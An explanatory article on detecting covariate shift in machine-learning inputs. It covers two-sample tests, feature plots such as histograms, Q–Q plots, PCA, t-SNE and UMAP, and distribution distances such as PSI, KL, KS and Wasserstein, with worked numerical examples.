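# Detecting Covariate Shift with Plots, Distribution Distances and Two-Sample Tests

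## What is covariate shift, and what does detecting it mean?

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs while the relation between those inputs and the outcome stays the same. A covariate is an input variable, such as a patient's age, a borrower's income or the brightness of a pixel. Analysts fit a model to past cases whose outcomes they know and then apply it to new cases. The inputs are often distributed differently in the new cases, for example because a lender has entered another region or a hospital has bought a new scanner. To detect the change, analysts compare a sample of older inputs with a sample of newer ones and judge whether the two differ by more than chance would explain.

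Most methods for training models assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that knowing one case gives no information about the others. "Identically distributed" means that every case, in training and in later use, comes from the same distribution, an assumption that fails under covariate shift.

### Three ways the data can change

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. Their joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome, splits into two factors:

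p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes how common each kind of input is, and p(y|x) describes how outcomes vary among cases with the same input. If p stands for the older data and q for the newer, covariate shift means that q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) equals p(y|x).

Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model uses a person's recent smoking habits to estimate their five-year risk of lung cancer. Then a public smoking ban leads people to smoke less. This changes the distribution of smoking habits in the population, p(x), but not the risk for someone with a given habit (Storkey sets aside complications such as passive smoking).

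Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is. The joint distribution also splits as p(y) p(x|y), and under label shift p(y) changes while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. When they train it in August, 0.1% of patients have the disease; by January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray.

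A change in p(y|x) is called concept shift or concept drift. The same input now leads to a different outcome. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of email spam filtering. When people's idea of spam changes, they judge a message with exactly the same words differently.

The term "covariate shift" came from survey statistics. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied cases where the observed people or items are not distributed like the population of interest. He proposed weighting each observation by the ratio of the two input densities. The 2009 book then brought "dataset shift" into use for any change in the joint distribution, with covariate shift as a special case.

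The term "covariate shift" has not been used consistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions and found one in which p(y|x) changes, whereas the usual definition keeps it fixed. Researchers who work on data streams call a change in p(x) "virtual drift" and a change in p(y|x) "real drift", and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the same terms.

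### What the inputs alone can reveal

The analyst has two samples. The reference sample holds the inputs taken as the standard, usually training or validation data, and their outcomes are known. The current sample holds newer inputs whose outcomes are missing. Outcomes can take 30 to 180 days to arrive for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, according to Solozobov (2026) in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. If P is the input distribution behind the reference sample and Q is the one behind the current sample, the analyst wants to know whether P equals Q. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set up the problem this way in *Failing Loudly*, their widely used comparison of detection methods.

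Knowing whether P equals Q does not reveal whether p(y|x) has changed. Anything computed from the inputs, such as a histogram, an average or the model's own predictions, depends only on x. If P equals Q, these quantities differ between the two samples only by chance, even if p(y|x) has changed.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a small example of this with one input, whose values form two bell-shaped clusters centred on −2 and 2. At first, a case at 2 almost certainly has outcome 1. They then keep the clusters in place but change p(y|x) to one that peaks near zero, so that a case at 2 almost certainly has outcome 0. A model that learned the original p(y|x) would be wrong about nearly half the data, but a histogram of the input would look the same before and after the change.

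Real data behave as the argument predicts. Solozobov altered 1.37 million Lending Club loans in several ways. When he changed the borrowers' features, the population stability index (PSI), a measure of the difference between two binned distributions, rose by as much as 1.84. When he changed only the link between features and repayment, the monitors did not change at all in any time window. None of them used repayment data, so this result is more a check on the logic than a discovery.

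Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proved a version of the limit for monitors that pool a model's estimates of its own error, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The test scored detection by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Pooling 10,000 estimates gave 0.955 when the photographs were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only their labels had changed. More data would not have helped in the second case. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes two distributions that differ only in their labelling, where no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data is enough to determine which of two models to use.

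So a comparison of inputs can miss a change in p(y|x). When the inputs have changed, it also cannot show that p(y|x) stayed fixed. For example, Solozobov applied identical changes to the features in two scenarios but disturbed the outcomes in only one, so a monitor that uses only the features must give the same reading for both.

Label shift produces the same ambiguity without any tampering. Suppose the only input in the pneumonia example is whether the patient has a cough, and that 80% of patients with pneumonia cough, compared with 10% of other patients (these figures are invented). If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the share who cough rises from about 10.1% to 13.5%, and the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia rises from 0.8% to about 30%. A wave of ordinary colds could also raise the share who cough to 13.5%, but leave a coughing patient's risk of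 pneumonia close to its original level. Because the share who cough is the same in both cases, it can't be used to tell them apart.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, express the gap as an equation. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are equal. The total divergence between old and new data is a sum:

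KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x)

Analysts can estimate KL(x) from the inputs alone, but they need outcomes from the current period to estimate KL(y|x). If they have some, they can test KL(y|x) separately with the method of Maia Polo and colleagues.

Methods that compare only inputs detect *input shift*, meaning that P and Q differ. Calling the result covariate shift also assumes that p(y|x) has stayed the same, which needs separate support. One source is causal knowledge. Smoking causes cancer, so it is reasonable to expect the risk for a given smoking habit to stay the same when habits change. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is often the more natural guess in diagnosis. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term "covariate shift" for problems in which the inputs cause the outcome. The other source is a handful of new outcomes. Storkey thought even a few were very informative about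 shift, and called it negligent, in most realistic settings, to deploy a model without checking it against some.

### From a plot to a test

Two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. If you split 200 customers at random into two groups of 100, the groups will usually differ somewhat in age. A plot shows this difference, a distance expresses it as a number, and a test compares that number with the values expected by chance when both samples come from the same distribution.

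Suppose the plot has one curve per sample, showing the share of customers at or below each age. The largest vertical gap between the curves is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. A distance of 0.10 means that at some age the two shares differ by ten percentage points. With 100 customers in each sample, chance alone produces a distance above about 0.19 one time in twenty, so 0.10 is unremarkable. With 10,000 in each, that threshold falls to about 0.019, so 0.10 is far more than chance would explain. (Both thresholds come from the standard large-sample formula, given for instance in Wong's lecture notes *Distribution shift* (2022).) The test can therefore give opposite results for the same plot and distance, depending on the sample size.

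The *null hypothesis* of a two-sample test is that P equals Q. The analyst computes a statistic from the two samples, such as the KS distance, and then a *p-value*, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Some statistics have a formula for the p-value. When there is none, the analyst uses a *permutation test*, which shuffles the cases between the two samples many times and recomputes the statistic each time. The analyst chooses a threshold beforehand, called the *significance level* and often set to 0.05. If the p-value falls below it, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and reports a shift.

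A *false positive* is a rejection when P and Q are equal. A valid test keeps the probability of a false positive at or below the significance level, so at 0.05 an analyst who makes a hundred comparisons in which nothing has changed should expect up to about five false positives. *Power* is the probability of rejecting when P and Q differ in some stated way. It depends on the size and kind of the difference and on the number of cases.

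The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, which here means that both samples came from one distribution. The p-value is therefore not the probability of that hypothesis, although Wong's notes introduce these tests that way, as is common. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, because the calculation doesn't account for how plausible a shift was before anyone looked. A small p-value also doesn't mean that the shift is large, as the 10,000 customers show, or that it harms the model's accuracy.

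Treating a failure to reject as evidence that nothing has changed is the opposite mistake, and probably a more dangerous one for someone monitoring a model. Suppose half of the reference population owns a car and 60% of the current population does. With 50 people in each sample, a standard test at the 0.05 level will detect that difference only about one time in six. With 1,000 in each, it will almost always detect it. An analyst with the small samples will usually see a p-value above 0.05 and may conclude that nothing has shifted. "No shift detected" is informative only alongside a statement of how large a shift the test would probably have caught.

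### Samples and single inputs

Comparing two samples differs from judging whether a single input is unusual, which is called anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection. Methods for detecting unusual inputs score each input separately, often using a trained classifier, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes. Rabanser and colleagues note that their problem becomes anomaly detection when only one new example is available. With a larger sample, their method captures the overall change but cannot decide whether any particular input is in or out of distribution.

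Scoring individual examples and comparing whole samples can easily give different results. Wong mentions a collection of pet photographs that goes from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs. Each new photograph is an ordinary picture of a dog or a cat, so a detector that scores them one at a time would not flag any of them, but a comparison of the two collections would detect the change from a fairly small number of pictures. Conversely, someone should check an upside-down X-ray found among ten thousand normal ones, even though it barely changes the distribution of the sample.

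## What do plots of the features show, and what do they hide?

Most analysts look at the data before they compute a distance or run a test. Plotting takes little time and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a batch of ages entered as 999. But a plot's appearance depends on settings such as the bar width in a histogram, and a flat plot can show only one or two features unless software compresses more of them into two dimensions.

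### Plots of one feature

A histogram divides a feature's range into bins and has a bar over each bin. To compare two samples, analysts overlay their histograms, using the same bins and setting each bar's height to the share of its sample that falls in the bin. With raw counts, the larger sample's bars would tend to be taller even if the two distributions were the same. If customers have become older, the current sample's bars in a histogram of age are higher on the right and lower on the left.

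Wide bins hide any change within a bin. With ten-year bins, customers aged 31 and 39 fall under the same bar. *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) plots the tips left by 244 dining parties in 10-cent bins, and peaks appear at whole and half dollars. One-dollar bins would hide those peaks, along with any later change in how diners round their tips.

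Narrow bins make samples from the same distribution look different. If two samples of 100 cases each are drawn from the same uniform distribution and plotted in 50 bins, each bin should hold two cases on average. By chance, many will hold none, one or four, so one sample's bar is often twice as high as the other's. With ten bins, the expected count is ten and the bars look much more alike. Redrawing the plot at two or three bin widths is a quick check, but it can't settle whether a difference that appears at only one width is real.

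A kernel density curve replaces the bars with a smooth curve, made by centring a small bell curve on every observation and averaging them all. The width of these small curves, called the *bandwidth*, has the same effect as the bin width. Suppose the reference sample has one peak, while the current sample has split into two equal clusters centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A bandwidth above about 0.87 merges the two clusters into a single peak and hides the split. A very small bandwidth gives each stray observation its own peak.

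Many programs choose the bandwidth automatically and make it narrower for larger samples, which can make two samples from the same distribution look different. For example, if a reference sample of 10,000 and a current sample of 100 both come from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), a common rule will give the current sample a wider curve with a peak about 7% lower on average. Using one bandwidth for both samples avoids this. The curves can also extend beyond the range of possible values, so a density plot of waiting times may show negative waiting times.

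A cumulative distribution plot, like the one used earlier to define the KS distance, needs no bins or bandwidth. The current curve lies to the right of the reference curve if values have risen, and crosses it if values have spread out around the same centre. A new cluster is harder to notice because it only makes part of the curve steeper.

A quantile–quantile (Q–Q) plot pairs each quantile of the reference sample with the same quantile of the current sample, such as median with median and 90th percentile with 90th percentile. If the distributions are equal, the points lie close to the diagonal. If the feature is age and everyone in the current sample is five years older, the points run parallel to the diagonal, five years above it. If the spread has doubled, the points follow a line twice as steep.

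These two plots differ most in how they show the tails, the rare values at either end. If the top 1% of incomes double, the gap between the cumulative curves never exceeds one percentage point, which is nearly invisible, but the last points of the Q–Q plot rise to twice their former height. Those end points are also the least reliable. In samples of 100 from a standard normal distribution, the largest value varies from sample to sample more than three times as much as the median does, so a few end points off the diagonal are weak evidence of a shift. Plots also can't show cases that are missing from the sample. A new group that makes up 1% of the current population will be absent from a sample of 100 more than a third of the time.

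### Changes in how features relate

Careful choices of bins and bandwidth do not help when the change lies in the relation between features. Suppose that two features each follow the standard normal distribution in both samples. Their correlation is +0.8 in the reference sample and −0.8 in the current one. Every histogram, density curve, cumulative plot and Q–Q plot of either feature will match, apart from chance, however large the samples are. The two distributions are nevertheless very different. The variance of the sum of the features is

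Var(x₁ + x₂) = 1 + 1 + 2 × correlation

which gives 3.6 in the reference sample and 0.4 in the current one. If a lender's model flagged applicants whose sum exceeded 3, it would flag about 5.7% of the reference population and about one in a million of the current population.

A scatterplot of one feature against the other shows the change immediately, because one cloud of points slopes upwards and the other downwards. But the number of scatterplots grows quickly with the number of features. With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 features, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Looking through the last set at ten seconds per plot would take about 58 days without a break.

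Even scatterplots of every pair of features can miss a shift. Suppose three yes/no features behave like separate fair coin tosses in the reference sample. In the current sample the first two still do, but the third is "yes" exactly when the first two differ. All three pairwise plots match because any two features have the same joint distribution in both samples, even though four of the eight possible combinations of the three features no longer occur.

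### Many features in one picture

Dimension reduction replaces many features with a few computed ones, which analysts can show in a single plot or use in formal tests. The oldest common method is principal component analysis (PCA), in which each component is a weighted sum of the features. The data vary most along the first component, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Features with large numerical ranges dominate these sums, so analysts usually standardise the features first. They should use the reference sample's means and standard deviations for both samples, because standardising each sample separately would erase any change in average or spread.

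The result also depends on which data the analyst uses to compute the components. In the example with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, components computed from the reference sample alone show the shift clearly, because the variance along the first one falls from 1.8 to 0.2. If the analyst pools equal numbers from both samples, the two correlations cancel. Every direction then has the same variance, and the first component depends only on random variation in the samples. This hardly matters with two features, since the plot shows both components. With a thousand features, the shift could easily lie outside the two components plotted.

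The amount of variance that the first two principal components leave out varies widely between datasets. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025) found that they held 49.1% of the variance in a preprocessed dataset of mouse brain cells, but only 6.6% for paragraphs from Wikipedia and 5.8% for human genomes from 26 populations. In the genome plot, one group of people overlapped with others and separated from them only along the third component. Overlap between two samples on a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that they match, especially when the plotted components hold little of the variance.

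T-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) and uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) try to keep neighbours together instead of preserving variance. T-SNE works in three steps:

1. For each case, the algorithm gives every other case a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two across all features, and scales the weights to add up to 1. It sets σ separately for each case. A setting called *perplexity*, roughly the number of close neighbours each case should have, determines how far the weights reach.
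2. It places the cases on a page and computes similar weights there from 1/(1 + r²), where r is the distance on the page.
3. It moves the points around until the two sets of weights match as closely as possible, as measured by the KL divergence.

UMAP works similarly but pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes clusters tighter and further apart. To look for a shift, an analyst pools the two samples, computes one layout and colours each point by its sample. A region with only one colour suggests that the other sample lacks that kind of case.

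### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew. One dataset had two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, but they looked about the same size on the plot. Another had three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another pair. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed this difference correctly, but lower values made all the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. They also plotted 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions, which formed clumps at a perplexity of 2. So a t-SNE plot can hide a change in spread or in the distance between groups, and it can show groups that don't exist.

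Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that biologists should stop exploring their data this way. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene-activity data with its 30 nearest on the plot. The average mismatch was consistently above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no overlap and 0.7 means about 14 of the 30 neighbours are shared.

Their most relevant test for covariate shift merged a dataset of cells from mouse embryos grown in the womb with one from embryos grown outside it, then measured what fraction of each cell's neighbours came from the same dataset. With one way of scaling the data, the two kinds of cell were well mixed in the full data but looked more separate on the UMAP plot. With another, the full data contained completely unmixed groups, but the plot looked well mixed. An analyst relying on the plot would have overestimated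 the difference in the first case and missed it in the second. Changing UMAP's neighbour setting from 5 to 50 also made groups that seemed to exist in only one dataset appear or vanish.

Computing a UMAP layout from the reference sample and then placing the current cases on it could hide even a drastic shift. When Chari and Pachter placed uniformly random points on a layout computed from real cells, the points took on a shape like that of the cell data.

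To show how arbitrary t-SNE and UMAP plots of cells are, Chari and Pachter (2023) wrote a program that arranges the cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved the data about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but objected that the measures only assess how well a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. Lause and colleagues instead predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the plot. They were right more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time for the elephant and for a plot of two principal components.

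This answers the elephant argument well and supports using these plots to look for a new cluster of cases, but not to judge how well two samples mix, because Lause and colleagues chose to reply only to that argument. They agree with their opponents that the plots distort distances and that analysts should check anything they notice in a plot against the full data.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) have since strengthened the critics' case on clusters in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, by proving that the same t-SNE plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from strongly clustered data or from data with almost no separation. This is possible because, in the algorithm's first step, adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies all of a case's weights by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels when the algorithm scales the weights to add up to 1. A large C makes all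 the distances nearly equal but leaves the plot unchanged.

Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE can hide outliers. They plotted 5,050 cases of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the fraudulent cases from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary ones. A new type of fraud is likely to start as a few unusual cases, so a t-SNE plot could hide this kind of covariate shift.

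De Bodt and colleagues, who include Leland McInnes, the lead creator of UMAP, still recommend such plots for generating ideas. They advise comparing several methods, colouring the points by details such as the date and place of collection, and testing every finding by other means. They also suggest drawing the points in random order. This is especially useful for comparing two samples, because if the software draws the current sample last, its points can hide the reference sample.

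### Looking at the images themselves

With photographs, an analyst can look at the images themselves. *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (Olson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface for comparing two collections of faces. In one version, the user picks a face that an algorithm has scored as unusual, and the screen shows similar faces from the reference sample on the left and the current sample on the right, stacked by score. If sunglasses appear only on the right, the user has found a shift. In the other version, the user starts from a cluster of faces.

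The researchers tested both versions of the interface on 60 people, mostly students. The reference sample had 5,000 celebrity photographs. The current sample had 9,000 unshifted photographs and 1,000 that contained a shift. In one task the changes were glasses, smiles and neckties; in the other they were hats and facial hair. Each participant did one task with each version, spending 10 to 20 minutes per task, and listed up to five suspected changes.

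The study also varied how the software measured the similarity of faces. For half of the participants it used a general image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for the other half it used a network trained to estimate the *density ratio*, which is how common a kind of image is in one sample relative to the other. The table gives the number of participants, out of 15, who found each change.

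| Starting point and network | Glasses | Smiles | Neckties | Hats | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single face, ImageNet | 4 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Cluster, ImageNet | 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Single face, density ratio | 7 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Cluster, density ratio | 11 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

Starting from a single face and using the density ratio worked best overall, although 11 of 15 people found the glasses when they started from a cluster. With so few people per version and 30 separate significance tests, this ranking is only suggestive. The differences in how often people noticed each change are much clearer, as 58 of the 60 participants noticed the hats and only 9 noticed the neckties.

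Participants also listed changes that had not happened, averaging 0.5 to 1.8 per task depending on the version. Every task contained a real shift, so the study did not measure how often people report a shift when both collections come from the same distribution.

### Hiding the real plot in a lineup

People readily see patterns in noise. Buja and colleagues proposed a check for this called the *lineup*, after the police procedure in which a witness has to pick the suspect out of a row of people. To compare a reference sample with a current one, the analyst shuffles the sample labels, as in a permutation test, but redraws the plot instead of recomputing a statistic. The analyst makes 19 of these plots, hides the real one among them and asks someone who has not seen the data to choose the plot that looks most different.

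If the two samples come from the same distribution, only chance distinguishes the real plot from the 19 shuffled ones, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it. A correct choice therefore gives a p-value of 0.05. More viewers can give stronger evidence. If five viewers each have an independent 1 in 20 chance, the probability that at least three choose the real plot is about 0.0012. That figure is probably too low when everyone looks at the same 20 plots, because a plot that stands out by accident may attract all of them.

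Lineups are particularly useful for plots of many features. Buja and colleagues took 72 leukaemia samples with 3,571 gene measurements each and searched for the two-dimensional view that best separated three types of the disease. The types looked well separated in the real plot, but also in most of the plots with shuffled labels. With so many measurements and so few patients, the search nearly always finds a view that separates the groups. The real plot still had the clearest separation of the 20. For the comparison to be fair, the analyst has to repeat the whole search after each shuffle.

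A lineup can also make a t-SNE or UMAP plot safer to use. The algorithm computes the layout without using the labels that mark which sample each case belongs to, so shuffling them changes only the colours. A false clump then appears in all 20 plots and gives the viewer no reason to pick the real plot. But the lineup can't reveal a difference that the layout has hidden.

Most experiments comparing lineups with ordinary tests have used regression, which predicts a number from one or more inputs. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) ran the first direct comparison in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*. Viewers had about as much power as a standard test when the data met the test's assumptions, and did much better when contaminated data violated them.

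In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment, with 443 participants and 7,974 judgements. The plots showed a regression model's errors, and the researchers built a flaw into each real plot. When the flaw was a curved pattern, a test designed for curves rejected in 69% of lineups and the viewers in 32%. When the flaw was uneven spread, the test rejected in 76% and the viewers in 56%. Viewers rejected only once when the test did not.

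Li and colleagues count the viewers' lower detection rates as an advantage, because many of the flaws the viewers missed were too slight to matter in practice. But for someone monitoring a model, those flaws could be early signs of a shift. The viewers didn't need to know what kind of flaw to look for, which gave them a clear advantage over the tests, each of which was weak against flaws it wasn't designed to find. Because lineups take up people's time, Li and colleagues recommend them mainly where no adequate test exists. Lineups are impractical for routine checks on hundreds of features, but an analyst could still use one for a single puzzling plot.

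## How can the difference between two samples be put into a number?

An analyst who monitors hundreds of features can't study a plot of each one every week, so most monitoring reduces each comparison to a number. *A Review and Taxonomy of Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2023) reviews more than 100 methods, excluding those that work only on a single feature. For a single feature, seven distances are common. Total variation, Kullback–Leibler (KL), Jensen–Shannon (JS), Hellinger and PSI compare the share of each sample that falls in each histogram bin. The KS distance and the Wasserstein-1 distance compare the values themselves, without bins.

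An invented example shows how they differ. A lender's customers are all aged 20 to 59, and the table gives the share in each ten-year age group for the reference sample and for two possible current samples, A and B. We assume for now that the samples are large enough to ignore random variation.

| Sample | 20s | 30s | 40s | 50s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Current, A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
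| Current, B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In both cases the 20s lose five percentage points, to the 50s in A and to the 30s in B. Six of the seven distances give A and B exactly the same value, although most people would call A the bigger change.

### Comparing the samples bin by bin

Write pᵢ for the reference share in bin i and qᵢ for the current share. *Total variation* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

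TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For both A and B, this is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. The sum is halved because every customer who moves changes the share of two bins. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) explains that total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. So at a value of 0.05, no group of bins has gained or lost more than five percentage points. One minus the total variation is the overlap of the two histograms, here 95%. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) argues for using an overlap measure in credit scoring because it is easy to interpret.

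The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, giving each bin its reference share as a weight:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

A bin that holds the same share of both samples contributes nothing, since ln 1 = 0. For A, the two bins that changed give KL(P‖Q) = 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.30) = 0.0102. Swapping the samples gives KL(Q‖P) = 0.0101. The two values are close here because the shift is small, but they can differ greatly when the shift is large.

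PSI, which du Pisanie and colleagues call something of an industry standard in credit scoring, removes this asymmetry:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, show that it is simply the sum of the two KL divergences. Multiplying out the bracket gives

PSI = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

and because −ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) equals ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), this becomes

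PSI = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

For A and for B the sum is 0.0102 + 0.0101, or about 0.020. Statisticians called this quantity the *Jeffreys divergence*. The name can confuse anyone reading across fields, because Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, use "Jeffrey divergence" for twice the JS divergence.

The JS divergence compares each sample with an even mixture of the two, M, whose share in bin i is (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

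JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It is about 0.0025 for both A and B. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, which it reaches when the samples have no bin in common. The *Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the shares:

H = √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

This gives 0.071 for A and B, on a scale from 0 to √2. Some programs divide the distance by √2 so that the maximum is 1, which gives 0.050 here. Taking square roots gives more weight to changes in rare bins. A bin that grows from nothing to 1% adds about a hundred times as much to H² as a bin that grows from 25% to 26%, while total variation counts the two changes equally.

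Each of these five formulas adds up one term per bin, and each term depends only on the two shares in that bin. A and B contain the same four pairs of shares in a different order, so each formula gives the same total for both. This suits a feature such as occupation, whose categories have no natural order, but for age it loses information about which bins are close together. Rubner and colleagues point out that such measures treat two cases in the same bin as identical and two cases in different bins as completely unlike, even if the bins are next to each other.

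### Using the order of the values

KS and Wasserstein-1 both compare the cumulative curves, F(x) for the reference sample and G(x) for the current one. The table gives the gap |F(x) − G(x)| at the end of each decade.

| Sample | End of 20s | End of 30s | End of 40s | End of 50s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The KS distance is the largest gap, 0.05 in both cases. It takes account of the order of the ages but not of how long the gap lasts, so it can't separate A from B either. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the whole area between the curves:

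W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

If ages are spread evenly within each decade, the area is 0.15 bin widths (1.5 years) for A and 0.05 bin widths (0.5 years) for B.

Rubner and colleagues call this distance the *earth mover's distance*, after another way of computing it. If each histogram is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. To get from the reference sample to A, 5% of the customers have to move 30 years, so the distance is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 years. For B they move only 10 years, so it is 0.5 years. The distance also equals the average gap between matching quantiles, which on a Q–Q plot is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (2015) develops this link with quantiles.

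Gibbs and Su show that when a feature has a limited number of values, W₁ is at least the total variation times the smallest distance between two values, and at most the total variation times the largest. With four decades and a total variation of 0.05, W₁ must lie between 0.05 bin widths, as in B, and 0.15 bin widths, as in A.

Another weakness of the KS distance is that it tends to be smaller for changes in spread than for changes in the average. Suppose both ends grow at the expense of the middle, so that the shares become 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. The total variation is 0.10, but the KS distance is only 0.05 because the cumulative curves cross at the centre.

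### How the bins change the answer

Merging two bins can lower a binned distance but never raise it. If the lender groups everyone under 40 together, all five binned distances for shift B fall to zero. For shift A, the total variation stays at 0.05, while PSI falls from 0.020 to 0.014.

So the analyst has to choose the bins carefully. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual activity at sea, uses the common method of dividing the reference sample into up to ten bins of equal frequency and leaving the outermost bins open, so that values beyond the old range are still counted. If many cases share one value, such as a debt of zero, some of the bin boundaries coincide and fewer than ten bins remain. Open bins can also hide changes in extreme values. If the richest 1% of customers double their incomes, they remain in the top bin and PSI stays at zero.

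Taking the bins from the reference sample also means that swapping the two samples can change PSI, even though its formula is symmetric, as Ba (2026) notes in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in the reference sample, while 80% of the current sample is spread evenly below 50 and the rest evenly above. Two bins split at the reference median give a PSI of 0.42, while two bins split at the current median give 0.15. Bins fixed in advance avoid the problem. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) instead takes five equal-frequency bins from the pooled data of all periods, but these bins move whenever a new period is added.

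Bins of equal width are instead sensitive to extreme values. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), a comparison of heart ultrasound datasets, spaces its bins evenly from the lowest to the highest value in either dataset. This is reasonable on clean data, but if one customer's age is entered as 999, ten such bins are each about 98 years wide, and all the other customers fall in the first one, which hides even shift A.

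A binned distance suits the many credit models that use age or income only in groups, because it measures the change in the inputs they receive. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise checking the raw values as well, because customers may be drifting towards a boundary that few of them have crossed yet. Tom (2023), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, proposes a stability index that needs no bins.

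### Empty bins

If nobody in the current sample is in their 50s, KL(P‖Q) contains the term 0.25 × ln(0.25/0) and is infinite. KL(Q‖P) stays finite because a term weighted by a share of zero counts as zero by convention. A category that appears only in the current sample makes KL(Q‖P) infinite instead. PSI contains both divergences, so an empty bin in either sample makes it infinite or, in most software, produces an error.

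Automatically chosen bins usually include an empty one, which makes PSI impossible to compute. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* describes 1,800 simulations, each comparing 1,000 values from a standard normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from a normal distribution whose mean was up to 2.5 standard deviations away. When standard software chose the bins, PSI could be computed for only 4 of the 1,800 comparisons. With four wide bins it could be computed for most of them, though small samples with large shifts still often left a bin empty.

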